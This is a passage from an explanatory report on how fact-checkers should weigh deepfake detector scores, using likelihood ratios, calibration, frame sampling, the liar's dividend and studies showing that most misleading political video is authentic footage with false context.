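LR = (chance of this result if the clip is fake) / (chance of this result if the clip is real)

The detector above flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real clips, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. This means that a fake is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a real clip, not that a flagged clip is 18 times as likely to be fake as real. To find the odds that a flagged clip is fake, a fact-checker multiplies the odds before the test by 18. At a base rate of 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of 18/117, or 15%. At 30%, they go from 3:7 to 54:7, or 89%.

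Forensic scientists in many countries already report evidence this way, and van Lierop and colleagues recommend it for deepfakes too. The examiner reports the ratio, and the court combines it with everything else it knows, such as how easily a suspect could have made the video.

Results for actual detectors can be much weaker than in the invented example. The table uses the error rates that Miyachi and Uys reported for BitMind's April 2026 detector on the 2024 collection. The last two columns give the chance that a clip is fake after each result, assuming that 30% of clips are fake.

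| Detector and threshold | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | LR of a flag | LR of no flag | Chance of fake after a flag | Chance of fake after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.11 | 89% | 4% |
| BitMind, normal threshold | 58% | 14% | 4.2 | 0.48 | 64% | 17% |
| BitMind, strict threshold | 24% | 1% | 24 | 0.77 | 91% | 25% |

With the strict threshold, a flag is strong evidence that a clip is fake, but an unflagged clip is almost as likely to be fake as it was before the test.

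A second detector may add less evidence than a fact-checker hopes. If two detectors made their mistakes independently, two flags with a likelihood ratio of 18 each would give a combined ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, but detectors trained on the same fakes make many of the same mistakes.

### Why "97% AI" is usually not a probability

Published fact-checks often quote a detector's score as if it were the probability that a clip is fake. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *Fact Check* (2026), cited a score of 97.2% for a video that supposedly showed flooding in Nepal. In October, it reported 98.8% for a clip in which the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to collapse. For a clip of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing, it reported 87.5% from the detection service Hive Moderation and up to 99% from its competitor Sightengine. There was also other evidence for the last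 two clips. A news outlet's video of Albanese's arrival showed no fall, and the Dell clip had first appeared on Instagram with a notice that it was AI-generated.

Such a percentage usually starts as two numbers inside a neural network, f for "fake" and r for "real". A formula called softmax turns them into a value between 0 and 1:

score = e^f / (e^f + e^r)

If f is 4.0 and r is 0.5, the gap between them is 3.5 and the score is 0.97. Training widened that gap because that reduced the penalty on the training videos, but this does not guarantee that 97 of every 100 new clips with the same gap will be fake. BitMind publishes its softmax scores without correcting them. Other companies may correct theirs, but a user cannot tell how well without seeing the tests.

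A detector's scores are calibrated if they match the actual share of fakes, so that 90% of the clips scoring 0.9 are fake. To measure how well a detector is calibrated, researchers sort clips into groups by score. If the clips in one group average 0.95 but only 75% of them are fake, the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size.

This error can be small on a familiar collection. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) reports 0.014 for its own detector on Celeb-DF and 0.056 for GenD, which tended to be overconfident. BitMind's detectors had errors between 0.03 and 0.09 on most collections, but 0.479 on a large set of manipulated and degraded face images, where their scores were far too confident. Scores can also be too cautious. On the 2024 collection, Miyachi and Uys found that about 87%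 of the items the detector scored around 0.65 were fake.

Calibration tends to fail on the generators whose fakes a detector detects least well. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three detectors trained on face swaps against many kinds of fake. The lower a detector's AUC on a generator, the larger its calibration error, with correlations of −0.98, −0.98 and −0.95. A simple correction fitted on labelled examples from the same generator reduced the error to between 0.008 and 0.06, even where the detector ranked videos poorly. A correction fitted on familiar fakes failed on unfamiliar ones, especially where the AUC was lowest. A fact-checker with one clip from an unknown source has no labelled examples for fitting a correction. Biswas could predict which generators would cause trouble from the detector's average uncertainty, without any labels, but that requires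 a batch of clips from the same source.

Even a calibrated score is accurate only for the mix of real and fake videos used to calibrate it. Suppose a score of 97% is correct in a collection where half the videos are fake. Because the starting odds are even, the likelihood ratio is 97/3, or about 32. On a platform where 1% of uploads are fake, the same score gives odds of 32:99, or a probability of about 25% that the video is fake.

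### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

Guo, Li and Tang (2026), in *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, show how a laboratory could convert raw scores into likelihood ratios. They ran a detector on still frames they had set aside from FaceForensics++. Scores clustered around 0.4 for real faces and 0.6 for fakes. Read as a probability, 0.6 would mean the picture was only slightly more likely to be fake than real, but for this detector 0.6 was a typical score for a fake and a rare one for a real face.

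Guo and colleagues drew one smooth curve for how common each score is among fakes and another for real faces. The likelihood ratio at a given score is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second. Hardly any frames scored between the two clusters, yet the smoothing produced ratios in the millions and beyond there. Guo and colleagues therefore capped the ratio at about 98 in favour of fake and about 230 in favour of real.

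On separate test frames from FaceForensics++, the ratio favored the wrong answer for 6.9% of the fakes and 9.2% of the real faces. On collections the detector had not trained on, its AUC fell to between 62% and 78%, and Guo and colleagues say the method needs more validation before forensic use. The curves apply only to material like that used to produce them. For a compressed clip of a politician, a laboratory would need scores from many real and fake clips with similar compression, and it would have to guess which generator to use for the fakes.

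### Why "no traces found" is weak evidence

A low score means the detector found few of the traces it was trained to detect. In the invented example, passing the test is fairly good evidence that a clip is real, because 95% of real videos pass and only 10% of fakes do. But the 10% applies only to fakes like those in the detector's tests. If the clip came from a new generator and the detector catches 20% of its output, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. A 30% chance that the clip is fake would fall only to 27%. Compression can have the same effect by erasing the traces. For generators whose clips usually score lower than real footage, as Grok Imagine's did with most of the detectors tested on DF26, a low score would be slight evidence of a fake.

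Ordinary filming conditions can also hide a fake. In early 2025 a US judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make deepfakes from a video of the judge chopping wood. They swapped in the faces of two volunteers, and detection programs failed to classify the results correctly. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) suggest in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* that the programs may have failed because the camera moved and zoomed, the face was sometimes small, and the axe or arms partly covered it. Footage of a candidate in a crowd has similar problems.

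If a newsroom writes "we found no evidence of AI manipulation," readers may think it has confirmed that the video is real. It would be more accurate to write that a detector did not flag the clip and to give the share of recent fakes that detector misses.

### A short edit in a long speech

Averaging the scores of sampled frames can hide much longer edits than the single altered sentence in the earlier example. If altered frames again score 0.95 and genuine ones 0.10, the average reaches 0.5 only when about 47% of the frames are altered. A forger could regenerate four minutes of a ten-minute address, and the video would score 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44, below a threshold of 0.5.

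A detector that samples frames can miss an edit. BitMind's detector takes about 16 frames from a video. If they were evenly spaced through a ten-minute speech, they would be 37.5 seconds apart, and a five-second edit would have a 13% chance of containing one. The detector groups its frames into short sequences and gives more weight to those with confident scores. This makes a short edit less likely to be averaged away, but it cannot help if no frame came from the edit. A slower mode covers the whole video with overlapping windows, but Miyachi and Uys did not use it for their published results.

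Checking every segment and keeping the highest score avoids both problems but, as with the Zelenskyy model, produces more false alarms. If errors are independent, a detector that flags no more than 5% of genuine ten-minute speeches can wrongly flag only about one ten-second segment in 1,200. That is much stricter than the 1% false-alarm rate at which BitMind's detector caught 24% of the fakes.

Editing only a small part of a picture can also lower a detector's score. Miyachi and Uys tested their image detector on photographs in which an AI program had filled in one region. For four such programs the AUC was about 98% or 99%, so the detector nearly always scored the edited pictures higher than real ones. At the normal threshold of 0.5, however, it caught only 41% to 53% of them, because many scored just below the threshold. It caught all of the pictures that the generators DALL-E 3 and FLUX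 had made from scratch. A lip-sync fake, which changes only the mouth, could easily fall just below the threshold too.

A fact-checker who doubts one sentence in a video can submit only that passage to the detector, preferably cut from the file without recompressing it. A clip this short gives the detector less data, but the genuine footage around the sentence no longer dilutes the score.

### When real videos are called fake

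Detectors often make their worst mistakes on real footage. Postiglione and colleagues compared 95 detectors with 200 people on two sets of 1,000 videos. One set came from DF40, a standard collection based on YouTube clips. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee, and the researchers made face swaps from the recordings. On the home videos, the average detector was right 53.7% of the time and the average person 78.4%. The detectors mostly erred by calling real videos fake, while people mostly took fakes for real.

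The detectors also made many high-confidence errors. Their judgements were off by more than 0.7, as when a real video got a fake score above 0.7, in 28% of cases on DF40 and 32% on the home videos, compared with 19% and 17% for people. Combining many people with many detectors eliminated these errors. Each video had about six human ratings on average. A newsroom could collect that many for an important clip, but it would have trouble running 95 detectors.

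People also mistake real videos for deepfakes, though less often. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 adults aged 21 to 40 watched short clips of public figures speaking, half of them deepfakes. They called 82 of 390 real clips fake and recognised 282 of 390 deepfakes, so a viewer's verdict of "fake" has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Their average confidence was almost the same for real clips (3.57 out of 5) and deepfakes (3.56), although they judged the real clips more accurately. The study used only 20 clips, and people scrolling through their phones may be less suspicious than participants who expect fakes.

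### The liar's dividend

A politician can exploit this doubt by dismissing a real video as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such false denials the liar's dividend, and they worried that the denials would become more believable as people learned that convincing fakes exist. Unreliable detectors can add to the problem. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real videos and make their mistakes independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one flags a genuine recording, and a spokesperson can quote that one. A journalist can reply that the other nine found nothing, but a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

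Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether such denials work, in five online experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read about it and others watched the video. The researchers then showed one of several responses, which they had written themselves:

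- no response at all
- a claim that the story was fake, stressing that nobody can know what is true any more
- a claim that the story was fake, blaming political opponents
- in one experiment, an apology or a plain denial

Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

When a scandal was reported in writing, politicians gained support by calling the story fake. Compared with silence, the first kind of claim raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either claim. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but not significantly more than a plain denial. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, the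 claims reduced the share who thought the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%.

Video was harder to deny. The researchers tested the two claims against video twice, and only one of the four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. That gain came from the claim blaming opponents, tested in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that heightened partisanship or greater awareness of deepfakes may explain it. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment.

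These results are reassuring about video, but they predate the generators that now make realistic speakers from a line of text. Someone who has seen such clips may find "that video is AI" easier to believe than participants did in 2022. The scandals were also fairly minor, involved former politicians, and came with an immediate reply, so a serious accusation against a sitting leader could turn out differently. Somewhat encouragingly, the gain in support disappeared in one experiment when a fact-check then rejected the claim.

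Doubt about genuine footage of leaders already has consequences. Schiff and colleagues recount that in Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. More recently, *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), an article by Βλαχάκης (2026) on the Greek site Techblog, included footage of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, among its examples of genuine videos that people dismissed as AI-generated.

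A leader can also cast doubt without naming a particular video. On 21 October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the news agency AFP, notes that he did not say which images he meant. Some of the images may well have been synthetic, so his accusation was not necessarily a lie. But nobody can check the claim without knowing which images he meant, and viewers may apply it to authentic recordings of the violence.

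### From a correct label to a prevented deception

Ho and colleagues argue that a detector with a good test score may still fail to protect people from deception, for two separate reasons. It may lack external validity, meaning that its score does not carry over to new generators, compression and other real conditions. It may also lack consequential validity, meaning that a correct result does not prevent harm. Even a perfect detector could fail to prevent harm, because the warning may come too late, the person may ignore it, or there may be no way to verify the caller.

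Their main concern is live impersonation on video and voice calls. In one case, an impostor posed as a Ferrari executive, and the person who took the call stopped the attempt by asking a question only the real executive could answer. In another, a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan withdrew when the employer asked to meet in person. Neither outcome depended on analysing the video or sound for traces of manipulation.

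One proposal is to measure the share of attacks that fail before the victim acts, the share of legitimate conversations that go ahead undisturbed, and the time between the warning and the victim's decision. If someone transfers money in the sixth minute of a call, a warning in the eighth minute is too late, even if it correctly identifies the deepfake. Since some attacks fail anyway, the test needs a comparison group without the defence. If 90% of attacks fail with the defence and 70% fail without it, the defence accounts for only 20 percentage points.

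The same reasoning applies to a fake speech released just before an election, where a correct verdict published after the polls close prevents little. The effects of a public video are harder to measure, though, because it may reach millions of people who make different decisions at different times.

The main objection is that some users need to know only whether a file is synthetic. A court may have to decide whether a video submitted as evidence came from a camera, and a platform may have to enforce a rule that synthetic media must carry a label. Ho and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to impersonation and fraud. Outcome measures also depend on the wording of the warning and the habits of the person who receives it, as well as on the quality of the detector, so an evaluator who finds that attacks still succeed needs separate classification results to tell whether the detector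 is at fault. Ho and colleagues would keep those results as one part of the evaluation. They have not yet built a test that measures outcomes, or shown that using evidence from the conversation, such as a caller's refusal to let anyone check their identity, prevents more deception than a detector alone.

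## Real footage used to tell a false story

Ho and colleagues were concerned with correct verdicts that come too late to prevent harm. When the footage is real and only the claim about it is false, even a prompt and accurate detector gives no warning, because it correctly labels the footage "real".

In 2016 the Latino media company mitú published an interview in which the actress Gina Rodriguez asked President Barack Obama about voting myths. In July 2026 social media users reposted a clip from it and claimed that Obama was telling people in the country illegally to vote. Goldin (2026) explains in the Associated Press fact-check *Posts falsely claim Obama urged noncitizens to vote in 2016* that the posts misrepresent his answers. Rodriguez had asked whether the election was rigged and whether voting could reveal information about a voter's family to the immigration authorities.

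No detector that examines only the video could tell mitú's post from the misleading ones, for the following reasons:

1. The detector computes its score from the file and nothing else. In the notation of the first section, the score is F(X), where X is the video.
2. One person can post the file X with a true description, and another can post the same file with a false one.
3. Both posts therefore get the score F(X), and no threshold can put them on different sides.

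The argument holds for any detector F that scores only the video, even a perfect one. Suppose 50 clips each appear twice, once with an honest caption and once with a false one. The honest and misleading posts have the same 50 scores, so any threshold flags the same share of each. The AUC for telling misleading posts from honest ones is exactly 50% if a tie counts as half a win. Better training data can help with new generators and compression, but it cannot change this result.

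Synthetic video has the same problem in reverse, as the table shows.

| | Honest post | Misleading post | Perfect detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded footage | Obama's interview, as mitú published it | The same clip with a false claim about what he says | "Real" for both |
| Synthetic footage | A satirical video with a clear notice | The same video without the notice | "Fake" for both |

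Most reposts differ from the original file because they have been cropped or recompressed, and a detector might learn that heavily recompressed clips are more often misleading. But fans, journalists and fact-checkers also repost degraded copies, and someone trying to mislead viewers can upload a clean one. The amount of recompression would show roughly how much a clip had been reposted, but it wouldn't show whether the caption was true.

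### Cuts, captions and banners

One objection is that misleading footage often contains edits, which leave traces. A clip of Obama that has circulated since 2014 is a good test. It comes from a speech of about 36 minutes that he gave to young Europeans in Brussels on 26 March that year. In the clip, he seems to argue that ordinary people are "too small-minded to govern their own affairs" and should surrender their rights to an all-powerful ruler. Check Your Fact (2020) found that someone had joined remarks from two parts of the speech. Full Fact's *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama’s views on democratic ideals* (2026) explains that Obama was describing a view of power that he contrasted with democratic ideals. PolitiFact had already rejected the clip when it spread by chain email in 2014.

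A program can often find where a recording was cut, because the speaker's head jumps from one frame to the next. But a news programme that reduces a 36-minute speech to three sentences also contains cuts, and editors routinely hide them behind a shot of the audience. Finding a cut doesn't show whether it changed the meaning, because that depends on the removed words, which are not in the file.

Some omissions leave no splice. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched a redesigned government website and recounted how technology executives had called it the biggest thing he had ever done. If that were true, he joked, "I've done a shitty job as president". The Democratic Party's Instagram account posted those words without the condition and commented that Trump was finally being honest. Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Admit 'I've Done A Shitty Job As President'* (2026) prints the full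 passage. Anyone can produce this kind of quotation by starting a clip a second or two late, and the result is one continuous recording with authentic sound and matching lip movements.

A second objection is that some systems use the caption as well as the video. The survey *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes FakeSV, a collection of short news videos with a program that also uses the accompanying text, viewers' comments and the publisher's profile. The comments and profiles improved its results. Such a system may well be more useful to a platform than a deepfake detector, but its success does not contradict the argument about video-only detectors, because it evaluates the whole post.

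Even a system that reads the caption may find nothing wrong, because people who make false claims usually choose footage that fits the claim. On 30 September 2026 an account on X posted a video with the claim that thousands of Iranians were on the streets. According to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Protests In Iran In Fall 2026* (2026), the footage had been online since 31 December 2025. The picture and the caption agree, and only the date is wrong. To notice the error, a program needs to search outside the video for the earlier copy.

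Training such systems is also hard. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a study of fact-checked misinformation, describes datasets whose makers create false examples by shuffling the captions of real pictures or videos. A program trained this way may learn to reject a caption about a football match under footage of a parliament. Dufour and colleagues note that these examples lack the deliberate choice behind real deceptions.

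Sometimes the false claim is inside the file. *Content farm videos on Merz, Starmer and Trump* (2025), by Germany's international broadcaster DW, examines a TikTok video about Chancellor Friedrich Merz with a banner announcing that the price of petrol was now fixed at €3 a litre. DW reports that there was no such policy and that the price was €1.64. The banner makes this file different from an honest one, and a program could read it. But an editor would use the same software to add a banner with the correct price, which would leave the same kind of trace in the picture, so only information about petrol prices can separate the two.

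### Ways to mislead with authentic footage

A "cheap fake" is a misleading video made by ordinary editing or relabelling, without generative AI. Dufour and colleagues sort false claims about images by what the claims misstate: the date, the place, the identity of a person or object, or the circumstances. These categories also suit video. The Iranian protest clip had a false date, and the Obama interview came with a false account of what he was saying.

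Real footage can be presented as if it were filmed somewhere else. *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory's fact-checking network, gives an example from June. Posts about protests in Albania against a property project by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, used images and videos from elsewhere, some showing football fans in Poland and Spain.

Editors can also change the order of a recording. An interviewer might ask a minister, "Did you take the money?" and hear "No", then ask, "Would you do the same again?" and hear "Without hesitation". If someone moves the second answer to follow the first question, the minister appears to confess to taking a bribe. Every frame is authentic and the lips match the voice throughout. A detector that looked for joins would find two or three, about as many as in an interview shortened for the evening news.

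An editor can make real footage misleading without cutting it, by changing its speed. In May 2019 a video spread on Facebook in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words as if drunk. The Washington Post reported that someone had slowed the recording to about 75% of its original speed and apparently adjusted the pitch of her voice so it would not sound unnaturally deep.

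Slowing a video leaves a trace. At 30 frames a second, each second of the slowed video covers only 22.5 original frames, so one frame in four has to be a repeat or a blend of its neighbours. But ordinary conversion leaves nearly the same pattern, since showing 24-frame-a-second film at 30 makes one frame in five a repeat. A mannerism model like the one for Zelenskyy would probably classify the slowed clip as genuine, because the speaker's head movements and expressions slow down together and the correlations between them hardly change. Lip-sync tests would also detect little, since the sound and the mouth are still in step. The surest test is to play the clip beside the original.

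Sound from another recording can change what a scene means. Full Fact's *Video showing crowd drowning out Obama* describes a Detroit rally in October 2022 where a protester interrupted Obama and the crowd responded by chanting "Obama". In the version that spread online, an obscene chant about Joe Biden, added from a different source, seems to drown Obama out. The picture and the chant are both real recordings, and Obama's lips still match his voice, so a detector of synthetic media has nothing to detect. An analyst might notice that the chant's echo does not suit the arena, but this would not prove tampering, because broadcasters also mix sound from several microphones.

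### Real pictures under a synthetic voice

An AI voice-over combines authentic pictures with generated sound, so a signal-level method can detect the sound as fake. DW found a TikTok video, viewed 578,000 times, in which a voice like Trump's delivered a harsh message about the leaders of France and Ukraine over footage of him. The detection service Hive rated the sound 99% likely to be AI-generated. In a similar case, Full Fact's *Another AI-generated video of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer circulates online* traced the video's opening footage to 27 January, when Trump was answering reporters' questions about a shooting in Minneapolis. His mouth did not match the words about Starmer, the British prime minister. A detector that examined only the pictures should have classified both videos as real, because the pictures were authentic.

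The Merz video is a harder case. Its synthetic voice was a narrator announcing the petrol price, not an imitation of the chancellor. Hive put the likelihood of AI content at 69.6%, but many honest videos also use synthetic narrators, so detecting one is little help in judging whether the announcement is true. If a human announcer had read the same script, the claim would have been just as false and the detector would have had less synthetic content to find.

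DW's British case comes close to that. A post on X, viewed more than 766,000 times, claimed that the UK had imposed a 10 p.m. curfew and would shut off television and the internet at night. The video showed a man speaking over photographs, with ominous music. DW rejected the claim by comparing it with the actual rules, which required platforms to check users' ages and included no curfew.

Such videos often come from content farms, accounts that publish large numbers of similar, cheaply made videos. Eva Maitland of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news websites, told DW that the low quality and high volume suggest a financial motive more than a political one. A platform could therefore limit such accounts based on how they publish, such as their repeated templates and phrases, without deciding whether each voice is synthetic.

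### Satire that loses its notice

Satirical videos of politicians can be harmless when viewers know they are satire. In September 2026, some people mistook a video of Trump making kissing faces in front of Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders for a real recording. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Trump Making Kissy Faces And Sounds* (2026) identifies it as altered satire. A reliable detector can show confused viewers that the scene is altered, but it can't show whether the person who posted the video meant to fool anyone, because the satirist's own copy and a deceptive repost get the same score.

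The account behind the Merz video stated in its profile that all its videos were satire, but anyone who downloaded the clip and posted it elsewhere would leave that statement behind. NewsGuard found that the curfew claim had spread from TikTok to Facebook and X, where viewers could no longer examine the account it came from. The statement may also be more a legal precaution than a description, and DW found that many commenters took the videos seriously.

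An AI label can become hard to find even when a video is shared through the platform's own repost function. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Woman Rescuing White Baby Reindeer* (2026) describes a clip that its creator had marked "AI Content" on Instagram on 5 October. When another account reposted it a day later, viewers had to open a menu and select "About this reel" to find the label. The clip involved no public figure, but the same menus would apply to a political parody.

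### Synthetic video that deceives nobody

Conversely, synthetic video can be honest. A mayor might publish an English message dubbed into Spanish, with regenerated lip movements and a note explaining how the office made it. A perfect detector would flag this video, so a platform that removed every flagged video would remove a useful translation.

The same file becomes slightly misleading if somebody deletes the note, because viewers may think the mayor speaks Spanish. A translation that adds a promise the mayor never made would be a serious deception even with the note. The accurate and inaccurate translations could come from the same program and carry the same traces, so the detector's score would not separate them. A Spanish speaker with the English original could tell them apart in a few minutes. A platform that bans undisclosed synthetic media would still need a detector to find candidates,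 but it would also have to check each post for a disclosure.

### How common each kind is

Most of the historical evidence comes from fact-checks. Dufour and colleagues had 83 paid raters annotate 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. In recent years, about 80% of the claims depended on an image, video or audio, and by the end of the period more than 60% of those involved video. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023, then quickly became more common.

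The raters classified the methods of deception only for images. False claims about an image's context were the most common method throughout the period with enough data to measure, ahead of altered images and images that displayed false text. Dufour and colleagues note that when the context is false, the image typically holds no forensic signal, because nobody has changed it. In most of these cases, the false context was written on the image. About 40% of the false-context cases did not fit the categories of date, place, identity or circumstances.

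*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives more recent figures that cover videos directly. Its dataset, CONVEX, is built from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users attach corrections to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only after raters with differing political views agree that it is helpful. The researchers searched notes from January 2021 to January 2026 for words such as "clip" and "footage" and obtained 86,131 pairs of a video post and a note. Some posts appear more than once because several people wrote notes about them.

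The researchers sorted the pairs using a list of phrases, such as "out-of-context" or "digitally altered", and a general-purpose AI model that received the post, the video and the note. If the two methods disagreed, the model sorted the pair again with the phrase-based answer as a hint, and the researchers took the majority of the three answers. They then checked 100 pairs of each kind by hand.

| Kind of video | Share of pairs | Labels confirmed by hand | Median time to first note | Posts on which raters reached agreement |
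|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 75.6% | 91% | 9.1 hours | 29.5% |
| AI-generated | 12.8% | 87% | 11.3 hours | 36.2% |
| Edited | 9.3% | 88% | 9.8 hours | 29.9% |

The labelling errors are too small to change the ranking. Even if 9% of the "miscaptioned" labels are wrong and all of those videos are AI-generated, miscaptioned videos would still make up about 69% of the pairs. Counting posts instead of pairs makes a small difference. Posts with AI-generated videos get fewer notes, an average of 1.61 compared with 1.85 for miscaptioned ones, so the AI-generated share of posts is probably nearer 15%.

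A perfect detector of AI-generated video would flag about 11,000 of these pairs and pass about 65,000 miscaptioned ones. A detector with the error rates of BitMind's April 2026 detector on social media videos would flag about 6,400 of the AI-generated videos and about 9,000 of the miscaptioned ones, so most of its flags would fall on authentic footage. Those posts are misleading, but a flag would give viewers the wrong reason, and the poster could refute it by showing that the footage is real.

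Chrysidis and colleagues ran a similar test on still images, giving three specialised detectors 10,866 AI-generated images and an equal number of miscaptioned ones, which counted as real. The detectors were right 58% to 62% of the time. One of them, RINE, recognised 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. A detector with a perfect score would have classified all 10,866 miscaptioned images as real, even though they were misleading.

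CONVEX covers only posts on X that somebody wrote a note about, so it does not measure how common each kind of video is on the internet as a whole. It leaves out posts that X or its users have since deleted, and notes that did not contain the search words. It also includes notes that never won agreement, so some labels reflect one user's disputed opinion. An AI-generated video that fooled everyone would be missing, so the 12.8% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The study does show that the public argument about misleading video on X was mostly about authentic footage.

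### The growing share of AI

The AI-generated share in CONVEX rose over time, fastest among videos, with jumps after the public releases of the generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The overall 12.8% therefore probably understates the latest share, but Chrysidis and colleagues give no yearly percentages for video. AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among the 1% of posts with the most engagement as among all posts, while miscaptioned videos were about as common in both.

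The share of European fact-checking articles that concern AI-generated or AI-altered content has risen unevenly. It was 14% in November (205 of 1,486 articles), a record at the time (EDMO, 2025), and 16% in December (252 of 1,605) (EDMO, 2026). It fell to about 11% in May 2026 and returned to 15% in June, an increase EDMO attributes mainly to a fashion for synthetic videos of football fans. These counts include images and sound as well as video. They also depend on what fact-checkers choose to investigate, and fact-checkers may be more inclined to pick a conspicuous AI fake than another old clip with a new date.

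SIMODS, a project led by Science Feedback, avoids that problem by sampling what people actually watch. Its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* draws on about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on politics, health, migration, climate and the war in Ukraine. The researchers sampled 500 posts from each of six platforms in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, weighting by views so that a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged which posts were false or misleading and which of those contained AI-generated pictures or video.

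Fact-checkers found AI-generated material in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. They judged by eye, so they probably missed the best fakes. Most of the other misleading posts on TikTok and YouTube presumably misled people by other means, such as false speech or text. Health, not politicians, was the main subject of the AI-generated misinformation, accounting for 57% of it on TikTok and 61% on YouTube, including videos of invented doctors.

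Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misleading posts had a visible label from the platform or the creator. The report gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and no labels elsewhere. These are probably shares of all the posts, not rates for each platform, because they add up to nearly 16.5% and could not average to it. The labels also differ in prominence, as TikTok puts them on the video itself, YouTube in the description, and Meta in a menu.

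A platform that reliably recognised synthetic video could label the other 83.5%, so viewers would know that an invented doctor does not exist. But if people come to expect these labels, they may trust everything about an unlabelled clip, including its caption. *Fact or Fake?* (2026), a study of detectors and misleading images, cites research in which authentic pictures made false claims more believable.

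### Whether researchers prepared for the wrong threat

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that researchers built detectors for a threat that did not materialize. Since 2017, many of them had expected fake videos of public figures to swing elections or destroy trust in video evidence. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfakes from 2017 to 2025, of which 389 addressed a specific threat. Of those, 276 (71.0%) dealt with face swaps and talking heads of public figures, 111 (28.5%) with synthetic voices, one with fake intimate images made by acquaintances, one with fakes spread through private messages, and none with live impersonation.

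Harm grew fastest in the neglected areas, such as child sexual abuse material and fraud. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against such material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In 2024 a finance employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were synthetic. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding the result of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain or the European Union.

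The evidence supports a shift of effort towards those harms, but "the wrong threat" is too strong. Raza sorted the papers with keyword rules and did not check a sample by hand, although public-figure video still dominated in a test that reassigned every doubtful paper. The category is also broad. Much of this research uses FaceForensics++, and a program that finds a seam around a politician's face may find one around a schoolchild's. Raza replies that there is almost no evidence of such transfer between categories. That is a good reason to test for transfer, but it does not show that transfer fails.

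The test of harm is also demanding, because researchers can hardly ever show that a single event decided a national election, and a fake can damage a politician or mislead voters without deciding one. Raza accepts that a political catastrophe may still come, and thinks precaution justifies some of the research but not most of it. Raza also finds little support for the idea that the research prevented the harm, because platforms' reports on the 2024 elections do not document widespread use of deepfake detectors, and nobody has produced a record of dangerous fakes that detectors stopped.

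Raza's categories leave out miscaptioned authentic footage, the largest group in CONVEX. That omission is reasonable in a paper about deepfakes, but it matters to anyone choosing a defence against misleading political video in general, because a better deepfake detector of any kind would address only a minority of the cases. Moving researchers from face swaps to cloned voices and fake intimate images would help the victims of those abuses, but it would do nothing about old protest footage presented with a new date.

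In Raza's election examples, people exposed fakes without detectors. In Indonesia, users and journalists identified a synthetic video of the former president Suharto, who died in 2008. Before Slovakia's election in September 2023, fact-checkers questioned a recording of the politician Michal Šimečka based on its context. In the United States, reporters and investigators with subpoenas traced a robocall in Biden's cloned voice to its source.

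## Checking a video against evidence outside it

The people who exposed the Suharto video and questioned the Šimečka recording used information that neither file contained. Fact-checkers use such information methodically. With a clip of a politician, they usually try four checks, in an order that depends on the clues they have.

| Step | What it helps to settle | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest copy | Whether someone altered the video, and whether the post gives a false date | No earlier copy is online, or search engines have not indexed it |
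| Find the full recording or a transcript | Whether the person said these words, and whether a cut changed their meaning | Nobody else recorded the event |
| Fix the place and date | Whether the poster is using the clip honestly | The picture shows nothing distinctive |
| Ask the speaker or the speaker's office | Whether the person said these words | Nobody replies, or the reply is a lie |

### A refused handshake

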